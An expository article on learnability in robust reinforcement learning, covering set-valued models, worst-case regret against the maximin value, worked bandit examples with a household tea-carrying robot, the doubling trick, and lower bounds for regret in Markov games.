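# Learnability in robust reinforcement learning: sub-linear worst-case regret over a class of models

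## Environments, set-valued models and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its decisions by acting and observing what follows. Its theory usually relies on models that fix the probability of each possible outcome of every action. In robust reinforcement learning, a model fixes only a set of probability distributions for each action. Whatever produces the outcomes (the literature calls it nature) may use any distribution in the set, including the worst one for the learner. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory of learning under such models. In this theory, a class of models is learnable if some algorithm keeps its shortfall against every model in the class below a constant times T^p, with p less than 1, after T rounds.

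### Rounds, rewards and regret

In each of the T rounds, the learner picks an action a from a set 𝒜 and receives an observation o from a set 𝒪. Its reward is r(a, o), a number between 0 and 1, and it knows the function r in advance. An algorithm π maps the history of past actions and observations to the next action, or to a probability distribution from which the learner draws it.

One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that moves objects, cleans and cooks in a home where people live. In a simplified version, the robot carries a cup of tea to the living room once per round, either by the hall or through the kitchen, and observes whether the tea arrives (reward 1) or spills (reward 0). Suppose for now that nobody else is at home, and that the tea arrives with probability 0.7 by the hall and 0.5 through the cluttered kitchen, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. This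 is a stochastic multi-armed bandit, in which each action, or "arm", has a fixed distribution of outcomes that the learner does not know.

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing its environment. In an ordinary bandit, regret over T rounds is T times the mean reward of the best action, minus the learner's expected total reward. Over 1,000 rounds, a robot that knew the probabilities would always use the hall and make 700 deliveries on average. A robot that keeps alternating between the routes averages 600, so its regret is 100, and this regret doubles whenever T doubles. A robot that tries each route 100 times and then keeps to the one with the better record averages about 680. Its regret of about 20 comes almost entirely from the 100 kitchen trips, each of which yields 0.2 fewer deliveries on average than a hall trip.

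Good bandit algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds T without knowing how far apart the actions' expected rewards are. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the standard method, which computes an optimistic estimate for every action and plays the action with the highest estimate. Either the estimate is right and the action is good, or the learner gains information that lowers the estimate. The method's regret is at most of order √(|𝒜| T ln T), where |𝒜| is the number of actions, and no algorithm can improve on order √(|𝒜| T) in the worst case. At the latter rate, playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces the regret per round to a tenth.

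### Realizability

Such guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true model is among those the learner considers. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption formally, in a framework that covers both bandits and reinforcement learning. An unknown model M* assigns a distribution over rewards and observations to every decision, nature draws from that distribution independently in each round, and M* belongs to the class of models that the learner starts with.

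The assumption that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class is hard to defend for an agent in the physical world. An exact description of a home, including the moods of the people in it, would need an astronomically large number of states, and Appel and Kosoy add that the computational complexity of the physical world far exceeds that of any agent inside it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the agent is itself part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent. The assumption is even harder to defend when the environment contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may itself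 lie outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent that its hypotheses do not cover. This is known as the grain of truth problem. A robot faces much the same problem in a house whose residents adapt to it.

Without realizability, the damage to prediction is limited, because a learner that updates a prior by Bayes' rule never falls behind any hypothesis in its class by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. But Demski and Garrabrant note that its beliefs can oscillate forever and its estimates of simple averages can be arbitrarily bad. For actions, the optimality results they cite for AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers all computable hypotheses, all assume realizability. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that a Bayesian agent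 with the wrong models can become confidently wrong. For example, if the family makes way for the robot in the kitchen for a month and then stops, a robot whose models all have fixed probabilities will keep expecting them to make way for some time.

### Earlier remedies

One response is to accept that the models are slightly wrong and add a term for the error to the regret bound. The usual test case is the linear bandit, where the learner assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of d numerical features of the action. If some linear function stays within ε of the true expected reward at every action, some algorithms achieve regret of order d√T + ε√d·T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar bound for reinforcement learning. The linear growth in T is unavoidable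 in the bandit case, since *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a lower bound of order εT by Bogunovic and Krause. With ε = 0.05, εT is 50 after 1,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million.

The more serious problem is that ε has to bound the model's error at the worst action. According to *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017), any algorithm with the optimal rate on truly linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problem where a single action departs from the linear rule. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows the error at an action to grow with the gap between that action's reward and the best reward, but the model must then be exact at the best action. Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations tend to hold in some regions and fail altogether in others. The robot's model may be excellent in an empty hall but useless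 in a kitchen full of children. That would make ε close to 1, and a bound of order εT would then be uninformative.

Another response is to let the environment change adversarially. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards may shift arbitrarily from round to round, and regret is measured against the single action that would have earned the most over the whole sequence. With finitely many actions, regret of order √(|𝒜| T) is still attainable. With infinitely many, the reward within each round must depend on the action in some regular way, for instance linearly. Kosoy gives an example that violates this requirement, in which drivers abruptly change their habits when the duration of a traffic light crosses a threshold. People who leave the kitchen once the robot exceeds a certain speed would also violate it.

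Adversarial change is harder still in reinforcement learning. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and the learner often acts in episodes of H steps. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) constructed a constant-size game in which a learner shares such a process with an opponent, and its regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight is at least of order min(T, 2^H) after T episodes. This holds even though the opponent follows one fixed strategy that depends on the history. For H = 30, 2^H is about a billion episodes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved a similar hardness result for learners who cannot see the opponent's actions. Sub-linear regret against the best policy in hindsight is possible when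 only the rewards change and the transition probabilities stay fixed, but people in a kitchen also affect the transitions, such as where the cup ends up.

Robust MDPs, which Aryal and colleagues trace to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, come closest to what the robot needs. A robust MDP assigns a set of distributions to each state and action, and nature picks one from the set at every step. But most research on learning in robust MDPs takes each set to be a ball around a central distribution and assumes that the learner trains on the centre, typically a simulator. This moves the realizability assumption to the simulator. Appel and Kosoy know of one earlier work, by Lim, Xu and Mannor in 2013, in which the learner interacts with the robust MDP itself. In that work, every set either has a single member or equals a set known in advance.

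### Imprecise beliefs and set-valued models

Appel and Kosoy keep the sets and drop both the balls and the simulator. Their basic object is the imprecise belief: a nonempty, closed, convex set Ψ of probability distributions over outcomes. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its limit points. The expectation of a quantity f under an imprecise belief is the worst case over the set:

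E_Ψ[f] = min { E_μ[f] : μ in Ψ }.

Suppose the family is now home, and people in the kitchen sometimes clear a path and sometimes do not. The robot knows only that the tea arrives with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The imprecise belief is the whole interval, and the worst-case expected reward is 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same interval would average it to 0.7 and judge the kitchen as good as the hall. The imprecise belief assigns no weights to the probabilities in the interval, so it does not define an average. Kosoy explains that requiring the sets to be closed and convex loses no generality, because adding all mixtures and limit points to a set leaves the worst-case expectation of every reward unchanged.

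The idea predates its use in learning theory, and a classic motivation for it is the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People typically value a $100 bet on either colour from the unknown urn below the same bet on the known one, which is worth $50. No single distribution explains this, because the values of the two bets on the unknown urn would add up to $100, so at least one would be worth $50 or more. If the chance of red can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each of those bets has a worst-case value of $40. The philosopher Isaac Levi called closed convex sets of probability distributions credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. In a 2024 master's thesis, Kosoy attached an unknown credal set to each arm of a bandit and called the result "imprecise bandits". Appel and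 Kosoy, who presented their theory at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, extended the approach to reinforcement learning and replaced "imprecise" with "robust".

A set-valued model M assigns an imprecise belief M(a) over observations to every action a. For the robot, M(hall) contains only the distribution with success probability 0.7, because only floors and furniture matter there, while M(kitchen) contains every distribution with success probability from 0.5 to 0.9. In an ordinary model, every M(a) contains exactly one distribution.

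Richer observations let a model make finer distinctions. For example, if the robot also sees whether anyone is in the kitchen, a model can fix the probability of a spill in an empty kitchen at 0.5 and leave entirely open how often the kitchen is empty and what happens when it is not. Kosoy studied a family of such problems, in which the model fixes some conditional probabilities for each action and nature controls the rest.

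### Environments and consistency

A model M specifies, for each action a, a set M(a) of distributions that the next observation may come from. An environment θ specifies the actual distribution, θ(h)(a), for every history h and action a. The environment is consistent with M if θ(h)(a) lies in M(a) for every h and a, and M is then a true model.

Nature may be non-stationary and may react to everything the learner has done, because this condition does not require one fixed distribution per action. Under the robot's model, the kitchen's success probability can be 0.6 in every round, or 0.9 for the first 300 rounds and 0.5 from then on. It can also depend on the last kitchen trip, for example if the family keeps out of the way after every spill (0.9 on the next trip) and gets careless after every safe delivery (0.5). The hall's success probability cannot vary in these ways. If it drops to 0.6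 after even one history, the environment is no longer consistent with M.

Because θ(h)(a) depends on the current action as well as the past, nature can respond to the action the learner has just taken. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, point out that this makes nature a more powerful adversary than the hidden opponent in the games they study, who moves at the same time as the learner. In Kosoy's reading, the adversary mainly stands for features of the world that are too hard to model, so the robot's family need not be hostile to it.

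The learner starts with a hypothesis class 𝓗, a set of set-valued models, and does not know which of them are true; more than one may be. If the family always keeps the kitchen at 0.8 or better, then M is true, and so is the tighter model whose kitchen interval runs from 0.8 to 0.9. The realizability assumption is much weaker here, requiring only that 𝓗 contain a model whose constraints the environment satisfies. That model can leave unconstrained anything the learner cannot describe. However, looser constraints can reduce the reward a model guarantees. A model that allows every distribution for every action is true of any environment, but it guarantees the robot no reward if spills are always possible.

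An action whose distribution keeps shifting has no single mean reward, so ordinary bandit regret cannot be used unchanged. Appel and Kosoy replace the mean with the worst-case expectation.

### Episodes as single rounds

So far each round has been one action followed by one observation, but reinforcement learning involves sequences of actions with lasting effects. Foster and colleagues fit episodic problems into the one-shot format by treating the choice of a policy as the round's single action. Suppose the robot's episode is a morning of H steps, and a state records where the robot and the dishes are. Before the morning begins, the robot commits to a policy, which gives the probabilities of its next move for every step and state. The observation is the trajectory, which is the full record of states, moves and rewards. The round's reward is the total reward over the morning, and T is now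 the number of mornings.

Appel and Kosoy apply the construction to robust MDPs. Within an episode, nature follows a rule that uses the trajectory so far to pick the next distribution from the set the robust MDP allows for the current step, state and move. Each such rule, combined with the robot's policy, produces one distribution over whole trajectories, and the set-valued model assigns to the policy the set of all these distributions. The family can therefore react to the robot during a morning, and can also behave differently on Tuesday because of what happened on Monday.

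This encoding makes the set of actions enormous. With 10 states, 2 possible moves and 5 steps, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, deterministic policies, so a regret bound that grows with √|𝒜| is too large to be useful. A useful bound has to exploit the fact that different policies pass through the same states, so running one gives information about others. The encoding also assumes that the state resets at the start of each episode. A cup broken one day is back on the shelf the next morning, although nature's later choices may depend on the fact that it broke.

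## The definition of learnability, part by part

When an algorithm π runs in an environment θ for T rounds, the result is a random history of actions a₁, …, a_T and observations o₁, …, o_T. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of π against a model M as

REG(π, M, T) = max { T · V_M − E[r(a₁, o₁) + … + r(a_T, o_T)] : θ consistent with M }.

V_M is the maximin value of M, the largest expected reward per round that a single action guarantees against every distribution the model allows. For the robot's model it is 0.7, because the hall guarantees 0.7 and the kitchen only 0.5. The expectation averages over the learner's own random choices and over the outcomes that nature's distributions produce. A hypothesis class 𝓗 is learnable if some algorithm π and some exponent p < 1 satisfy

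max { REG(π, M, T) : M in 𝓗 } = O(T^p),

where O(T^p) means at most C · T^p, for some constant C, once T is large. Without the maxima, the condition reads as follows. There are constants C and p < 1 and an algorithm whose expected total reward over T rounds is at least T · V_M − C · T^p, for every model M in the class, every environment consistent with M and every large T.

### The order of the quantifiers

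The definition fixes the algorithm before the model, so one algorithm has to work for the whole class. If the order were reversed, every class would be learnable, because a learner that knows M can play M's best guaranteed action in every round and earn at least V_M on average. For the same reason, a class with a single model is always learnable, with zero regret. Regret here measures the reward lost by not knowing which models are true. It excludes the losses nature can cause a learner who does know, since V_M already accounts for them.

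Kosoy and Pathak describe the same setting as a game in which an adversary secretly picks a model from the class at the start and then makes nature's choices in every round. The maxima over models and environments come after the choice of algorithm, so the adversary can tailor the model and the environment to the algorithm. It cannot predict the learner's random draws, but it can respond to each one.

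REG(π, M, T) is never negative, because one environment consistent with M always uses the worst distribution for the chosen action, and no algorithm averages more than V_M there. That environment is not always the most harmful. A learner that tests its arms may do worse in an environment that gives high rewards during the test and low rewards afterwards.

C and p may depend on the class but not on the individual model, and this matters even for ordinary bandits. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, recall that UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, has regret at most of order (8/Δ) ln T with two arms, where Δ is the gap between their mean rewards. For the robot alone at home, Δ is 0.2 and the expression is about 370 after 10,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.002 it is about 37,000, which is more than the total reward available. The regret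 grows only logarithmically for each fixed pair of arms, but the exponent for the class of all pairs is 1/2 because of the √(|𝒜| T) lower bound.

Any exponent p below 1 is enough, although at p = 0.99, reducing the regret per round to a tenth takes 10^100 times as many rounds. The constant C can also be arbitrarily large. Kosoy and Pathak observe that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to adversarial bandits, where a learner can achieve regret of order √(|𝒜| T). The arm that guarantees V_M earns at least that much on average whatever nature does, so a learner that does nearly as well as the best fixed arm also earns nearly V_M or more. Every class with finitely many actions is therefore learnable, even if it contains infinitely many models. This includes the robot's 2^50 policies, although the bound then falls below T only after 2^50 mornings.

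### A learnable class with two arms

One algorithm can work for two models. For example, suppose each of two arms gives a reward of 0 or 1. Under model M₁, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.7 in every round, and arm 2 is unconstrained. Under model M₂, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.6 in every round, and arm 1 is unconstrained. The maximin values are 0.7 for M₁ and 0.6 for M₂.

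Let T be 10,000. A learner that always plays arm 1 has no regret under M₁. Under M₂, nature can make arm 1 give no reward, and the regret is then 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000. Another learner tries each arm 100 times and then always plays the one with the better record. This strategy worked well for the robot when nobody else was at home, but it does hardly better under M₂, because nature can make arm 1 give a reward every time during the trial and never again. The learner then collects about 160 in total, and its regret is about 5,840.

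The learner can succeed by continuing to check arm 1's rewards for as long as it plays that arm. Let S_n be the total reward from the first n pulls of arm 1. The learner plays arm 1 until S_n falls below 0.7n − √(n ln T), then switches permanently to arm 2.

Suppose M₁ is true. While the learner stays with arm 1, it earns at least 0.7 per round on average, so only a mistaken switch can cause regret. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the sum of n outcomes between 0 and 1 falls more than x below the sum of their conditional expectations with probability at most exp(−2x²/n). The inequality allows each outcome's distribution to depend on the past, so it holds even if nature reacts to the learner. With x = √(n ln T), this probability is at most 1/T². There are at most T values of n to check, so the probability that the learner ever switches is at most 1/T. A switch adds at most 0.7T to the regret,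 so the expected regret is at most 0.7.

Now suppose M₂ is true. After a switch the learner earns at least 0.6 per round on average, so only the rounds on arm 1 can cause regret. If the switch comes after pull n + 1, the total after n pulls was still at least 0.7n − √(n ln T). The regret over those n + 1 rounds is then at most

0.6(n + 1) − S_n ≤ 0.6 − 0.1n + √(n ln T).

The right-hand side is largest at n = 25 ln T, where it equals 0.6 + 2.5 ln T. If the learner never switches, the same calculation gives at most 2.5 ln T. For T = 10,000, the larger bound is 23.6.

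Nature can cause this much regret. It lets arm 1 pay just often enough to stay above the threshold for 230 pulls, then withholds payment on pull 231. The learner switches to arm 2 with a total of 115, while the benchmark is 0.6 × 231 = 138.6. Arm 2 then pays with probability exactly 0.6, so the expected regret stops growing. The worst-case regret is therefore about 24, compared with 6,000 for always playing arm 1. Over a million rounds, it is about 35. Since ln T grows more slowly than any positive power of T, the class is learnable with any p above 0.

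### When the learner does not know T

The switching rule contains ln T, so the learner must know the number of rounds in advance. The definition permits this, because π may be a different algorithm for each T. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also uses T, and they point to the doubling trick as a way to remove this dependence. With the doubling trick, the learner runs the algorithm with a horizon of one round, then two, four, eight and so on, and forgets everything at each restart.

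Restarting is harmless in the robust setting because a true model stays true, so nature still has to choose from the model's sets whatever happened before the restart. The regret in each stage is therefore within the bound for a stage of that length, and the total regret is the sum over the stages. The final stage may be cut short, but the bound for the full stage still applies because nature could have completed the stage with its worst distributions, which never lowers the regret.

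Suppose the algorithm's regret is at most c√T when it knows T. If the last stage has length 2^k, the regret of all stages is at most

c(1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^k)) < c · √(2^k) · √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41 · c√(2^k).

By then at least 2^k rounds have begun, so the regret is at most about 3.4 times the original bound. Besson and Kaufmann calculate that a growth factor of about 2.62 instead of 2 lowers this multiple to 3.33. For a bound of order T^p with p between 0 and 1, doubling multiplies the bound by 2^p/(2^p − 1) and leaves the exponent unchanged. The same classes are therefore learnable whether or not the learner knows T.

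The stages have to become longer. If the learner restarted every 1,000 rounds, for example, learning would add the same amount to the regret bound in each stage, so the bound would grow in proportion to T.

Doubling also weakens logarithmic bounds. In the two-arm example, 10,000 rounds end in the fourteenth stage, and the bounds for the fourteen stages add up to about 166 instead of 24. In general, a bound of order ln T becomes one of order (ln T)². Besson and Kaufmann prove that for ordinary stochastic bandits no fixed growth factor avoids this loss. Making each restart time roughly the square of the previous one preserves logarithmic bounds up to a factor of four, but the bound they can prove for this schedule is useless for an algorithm with √T regret. The loss doesn't affect learnability, because (ln T)² also grows more slowly than every positive power of T.

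### Good regret on every model, but no uniform bound

The next example has one arm for each natural number. In model M_i, arm i always gives reward 1 and every other arm always gives reward 0. These are ordinary models, in which nature has no choice, so the difficulty comes entirely from the size of the class.

A learner can try the arms in order and stay with the first one that gives a reward. If M_i is true, it gets no reward for i − 1 rounds and the maximum in every round after that, so its regret against M_i is at most i − 1 for any T. But for any given T, infinitely many models have i > T, and under those models the learner does not reach the rewarding arm within T rounds, so its worst-case regret is T.

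No other algorithm does better. In T rounds, a learner that sees only zeros tries at most T different arms, so its probabilities of trying each of the arms 1 to N add up to at most T. At least one of these arms, say arm i, therefore has a probability of at most T/N of being tried. If M_i is true, the learner sees only zeros until it tries arm i, so it earns nothing with probability at least 1 − T/N. With N = 10T, the regret against M_i is at least 0.9T, and larger values of N bring it arbitrarily close to T.

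*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) gives this class as an example of one that is not learnable. Its definition requires a single function that grows more slowly than T and bounds the regret for all models and all T. Looser wording can hide this requirement. For example, Kosoy and Pathak require a learner with sub-linear regret for all true hypotheses, and the countable class would meet that condition if it were checked separately for each model. Appel and Kosoy's definition rules the class out because it takes the maximum over M for each T.

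Uniformity also determines what can be known about a learner's regret at a given moment. If a learner tries the arms in order and the first million give no reward, its regret will eventually stop growing, but there is no way to tell when. A uniform bound gives a number of rounds after which the regret per round is below 0.01, whichever model is true. Such a number exists if the class contains only the first N models, because the regret from trying the arms in order is then at most N − 1.

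Theorists sometimes use bounds that depend on the model because no better bounds are available. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) gives such a bound for arms with hidden states. Sub-linear worst-case bounds are unattainable for general classes of these problems, but one algorithm achieves regret only slightly above logarithmic on each individual problem.

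### Sub-linear without a power law

Regret per round can also tend to zero, uniformly over the class, while the class still fails Appel and Kosoy's criterion. In one example, there are infinitely many arms grouped into blocks, with 2^k arms in block k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each model, exactly one arm gives a reward. If that arm is in block k, its reward is always 1/k, so the model's maximin value is 1/k. The rewarding arm is harder to find when it is in a later block, but its reward is also smaller.

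The learner tries every arm, block by block, and stays with the one that gives the reward. The first k blocks contain fewer than 2^(k+1) arms, and each round without the reward adds 1/k to the regret. The regret against a model whose reward lies in block k is therefore at most the smaller of T/k and 2^(k+1)/k. If k is at least log₂T − 1, then T/k is at most T/(log₂T − 1). For smaller k, 2^(k+1)/k is at most T/(log₂T − 1), because it never decreases as k grows and reaches that value at k = log₂T − 1. For T ≥ 8, the worst-case regret is at most T/(log₂T − 1).

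For the lower bound, let block k be the first with at least 2T arms. By the same counting argument as in the countable class, this block has an arm that a learner who sees only zeros tries within T rounds with probability at most 1/2. If that arm is the one that gives a reward, the regret is at least T/(2k). Since k is less than log₂T + 2, every algorithm has a worst-case regret above T/(2 log₂T + 4).

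The best possible worst-case regret is therefore of order T/log T. After 2^20 rounds (about a million), it is between about 25,000 and 55,000, or 0.024 to 0.053 per round. After 2^40 rounds, the regret per round is between 0.012 and 0.026. The learner must roughly square the number of rounds to halve its regret per round, whereas under a √T bound it would only need four times as many rounds.

Growth of T/log T is sub-linear, but no power law with p < 1 bounds it, because the ratio of T/log T to T^p is T^(1−p)/log T, which grows without limit. The class is therefore not learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense. An experiment might never reveal this, because the distinction depends on what happens as T goes to infinity. After 2^20 rounds, for example, T/log₂T is about 52,000 and T^0.9 is about 262,000, and T/log₂T becomes larger only after more than 2^58 rounds.

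*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) defines learnability differently. In its setting, an adversary picks a reward function from a known class for each round, either all in advance or in response to the learner. The class is learnable if some algorithm's worst-case regret grows more slowly than T, with no further condition on the rate. The block example is learnable under this definition. For any α > 0, only the finitely many arms in blocks with k < 1/α can ever give a reward above α, so a learner that matches the best of those arms has regret of at most α per round against the best arm overall.

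The definition uses a power law partly because Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. For some classes, the lower bound is of order T^(1/2) and the upper bound, leaving aside the regret from estimating the model, is of order T^(3/4). Such bounds can show whether any exponent below 1 is possible, but not which exponent is best.

Kosoy and Pathak have a further reason for requiring a power law, which concerns computing time. They call a learner computationally efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in the size s of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most a polynomial in s times T^(1−α), for some fixed α > 0. If the definition required only sub-linear regret, it would exclude very little. A learner that needs 2^s steps of computation could play arbitrarily for the first 2^s rounds and start computing only then, when 2^s is no larger than the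 number of rounds played. For each fixed problem, the delay adds a fixed amount of regret, so the regret would still be sub-linear. The power law excludes such a learner, because at T = 2^s its regret may be a constant fraction of T, which exceeds any polynomial in s times T^(1−α) once s is large.

### What the guarantee gives in a benign environment

The regret bound holds in every environment consistent with a model in the class, including friendly ones. Dividing it by T gives

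average expected reward ≥ V_M − C · T^(p−1)

for every true model M at once, and therefore for the true model with the largest maximin value. Appel and Kosoy conclude that an algorithm with low regret on the whole class exploits environments that are not adversarial. Its average reward comes close to the best maximin value among the true models, or exceeds it.

Suppose the robot's class contains its original model and the tighter one, whose kitchen interval runs from 0.8 to 0.9. The original model's maximin value is 0.7, achieved by taking the hall, and the tighter model's is 0.8, achieved by going through the kitchen. When both models are true, a robot that learns this class must average at least 0.8 deliveries per round in the long run, even though the original model is also true. If only the original model is true, the robot must average at least 0.7.

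The guarantee does not bound regret against the best action in hindsight. Suppose that in the two-arm example, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in every round, and arm 2 does so with probability 0.95. Both models are true, and the better maximin value is 0.7, so the benchmark over 10,000 rounds is 7,000. The switching rule almost certainly stays with arm 1 and earns about 9,000, which beats the benchmark by about 2,000, though arm 2 would have earned about 9,500. Neither model contains a constraint that implies so high a reward from arm 2.

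The definition guarantees nothing if no model in the class is true, and even a brief violation can make a model false. Suppose arm 1 gives no reward in the first 19 rounds and then gives one with probability 0.7 in every later round, while arm 2 never gives a reward. Both models are false, M₁ only because of those 19 rounds. With T = 10,000, the switching rule leaves arm 1 after 19 failures, never returns to it, and gets no reward in the remaining 9,981 rounds. A designer who wants a guarantee that covers such lapses has to include them in the class, for instance by adding a model that allows arm 1 a limited number of bad rounds. That would mean grouping many pulls into one longer round, because a set-valued model in this framework constrains every round in the same way.

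## The benchmark: the best reward that can be guaranteed

Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with V_M, the highest reward that someone who knew the model M could guarantee. Research on adversarial environments more often uses the best fixed policy in hindsight. Liu, Wang and Jin illustrate the difference with an opponent who plays rock in the first half of a series of rock-paper-scissors games and paper in the second half. If a win counts 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, always playing paper would earn 750 over 1,000 games. Picking each move with probability 1/3 earns 500 on average whatever the opponent does, and no strategy guarantees more. A learner that plays this way ignores the opponent's past moves, yet it has no expected regret against the guaranteed value. Its expected regret against the best fixed move is 250.

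With only three moves, the stronger benchmark looks preferable because a learner can achieve sub-linear regret against the best of them. In episodic problems, however, regret against this benchmark grows exponentially.

### Lower bounds for regret in hindsight

The lower bounds concern Markov games. A Markov game is like a Markov decision process, except that an opponent also makes a move at each step, and the two moves together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In episode t the learner follows a policy μ_t and the opponent a policy ν_t. Let V(μ, ν) be the learner's expected total reward in an episode when the players use μ and ν. The learner's regret in hindsight after T episodes is

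max over μ of Σ_t [V(μ, ν_t) − V(μ_t, ν_t)].

This comparison varies the learner's policy and holds the opponent's policies fixed, even if the opponent would have played differently against a different learner.

Tian and colleagues proved that when the opponent's moves are hidden, this regret can be at least of order min{√(2^H T), T}, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Their construction works like a combination lock. In a slightly simplified version, the learner is in room 0 or room 1 at each of H steps and presses one of two buttons. At each step, one room is good and the other is bad. From the good room, the correct button leads to the next good room and the wrong button leads to the next bad room. From a bad room, both buttons lead to the next bad room. The only reward comes at the end, and it is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε in the good room and 1/2 − ε in the bad one.

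A secret code of H zeros and ones, the same in every episode, determines the correct buttons. If the code's entry for a step is x, the correct button is x in room 0 and the opposite button in room 1. In each episode, the opponent randomly chooses which room is good at each step, and the learner starts in the good room half the time. The sequence of rooms then looks like a series of fair coin tosses, whatever the learner presses. Only the final reward carries information about the code. Its mean is 1/2 if the learner pressed the correct button at every step, and 1/2 − ε otherwise. The learner therefore faces a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each possible code, and one arm has a mean reward ε higher than the rest.

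Distinguishing a mean of 1/2 from a mean of 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² attempts, so testing every code takes about 2^H/ε² episodes. If ε is √(2^H/T), this number equals T. The learner then tries wrong codes in a constant fraction of the T episodes and loses ε in each, so its regret is of order εT = √(2^H T). When T is too small for this choice, Tian and colleagues set ε to 1/4, and the regret is proportional to T. The policy that always presses the correct button does not depend on which rooms are good, so the same policy is best in every episode.

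The opponent needs only four moves per step to implement the lock. Each of the learner's two buttons can lead to either of two rooms, and the opponent's move selects one of the four combinations. With H = 20, there are about a million codes, and the learner would need, up to a constant factor, 100 million episodes to bring its regret per episode down to 0.1.

Liu, Wang and Jin derive a bound of order min(T, 2^H) from a game with one state. Each player has two moves, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if its move at the last step matches the opponent's. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a fair coin for every step and plays the results in order. No learner earns this reward in more than half of the episodes on average, even if the opponent reveals all its moves after each episode.

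The benchmark in this example includes policies that react to the opponent's earlier moves within the episode. The opponent's first H − 1 moves form one of 2^(H−1) possible sequences, which acts as a serial number for the episode. In hindsight, some policy reads the serial number and plays the move that matched in that episode. If T is at most 2^(H−2), more than half of the episodes on average have a serial number that no other episode shares. The policy wins all of these and at least half of the others, so it wins at least three quarters overall. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/4, and for H = 30 this holds for the first 268 million episodes. The policy's advantage over the learner comes entirely from memorising coin tosses that nobody could have predicted.

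Regret in hindsight can still be sub-linear if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode and either the benchmark policies look only at the current step and state or the opponent uses few distinct policies. Liu, Wang and Jin give algorithms for both cases, but they also prove that such learning is computationally hard, even when the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies. In their proof, each step of an episode sets one true-or-false variable, and the opponent secretly picks one logical clause that the learner has to satisfy. A policy that succeeds against every clause solves the satisfiability problem. An efficient learner would therefore yield efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

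### The Nash value

Tian and colleagues respond to their lower bound by replacing the benchmark. They use the minimax value of the game,

V* = max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν),

which is also the learner's expected reward in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Nash-value regret is the sum over episodes of V* − V(μ_t, ν_t). If starting states vary, each episode's V* is the value from its own starting state. A policy μ* that attains V* earns at least V* against every ν_t, so

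max over μ of Σ_t V(μ, ν_t) ≥ Σ_t V(μ*, ν_t) ≥ T · V*.

Nash-value regret is therefore never larger than regret in hindsight. In the lock game, an opponent who always steers the learner into the bad room limits the learner's average reward to 1/2 − ε. Every policy averages at least that against any opponent, so V* is 1/2 − ε and Nash-value regret is never positive. In the coin-tossing game, V* is 1/2, which every learner earns. Appel and Kosoy cite the lower bound of Tian and colleagues as their reason for choosing the maximin value.

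The new benchmark removes the impossibility because it is much lower, and in the lock game any learner meets it. It can also be far below what the learner could earn when the other players are not hostile. For games with several players, Tian and colleagues treat all the others as one opponent, because they might collude against the learner. This benchmark is no larger than what the learner would earn in an equilibrium of the original game. For example, a robot in a family home would have to match only what it could earn if everyone in the house worked together against it.

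### An opponent who sees the move

How much a learner can guarantee also depends on what nature knows when it chooses. In a version of matching pennies, the learner and nature each show heads or tails, and the learner receives 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. If both choose at the same time, the learner can toss its coin and win half the time on average, so the value is 1/2. If nature sees the learner's coin before choosing, it can always show the other side, so the value is 0.

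The same difference appears in any game where the learner plays action a with probability p(a), nature responds with b, and the reward is r(a, b). The learner's guaranteed reward is

- Σ_a p(a) · min_b r(a, b) if nature sees the action,
- min_b Σ_a p(a) · r(a, b) if both choose at once.

If nature sees the action before responding, a mixture guarantees only the average of what its individual actions guarantee, so no mixture beats the best single action. If the agent and nature choose at the same time, nature has to use one response against the whole mixture, and the guarantee can be higher.

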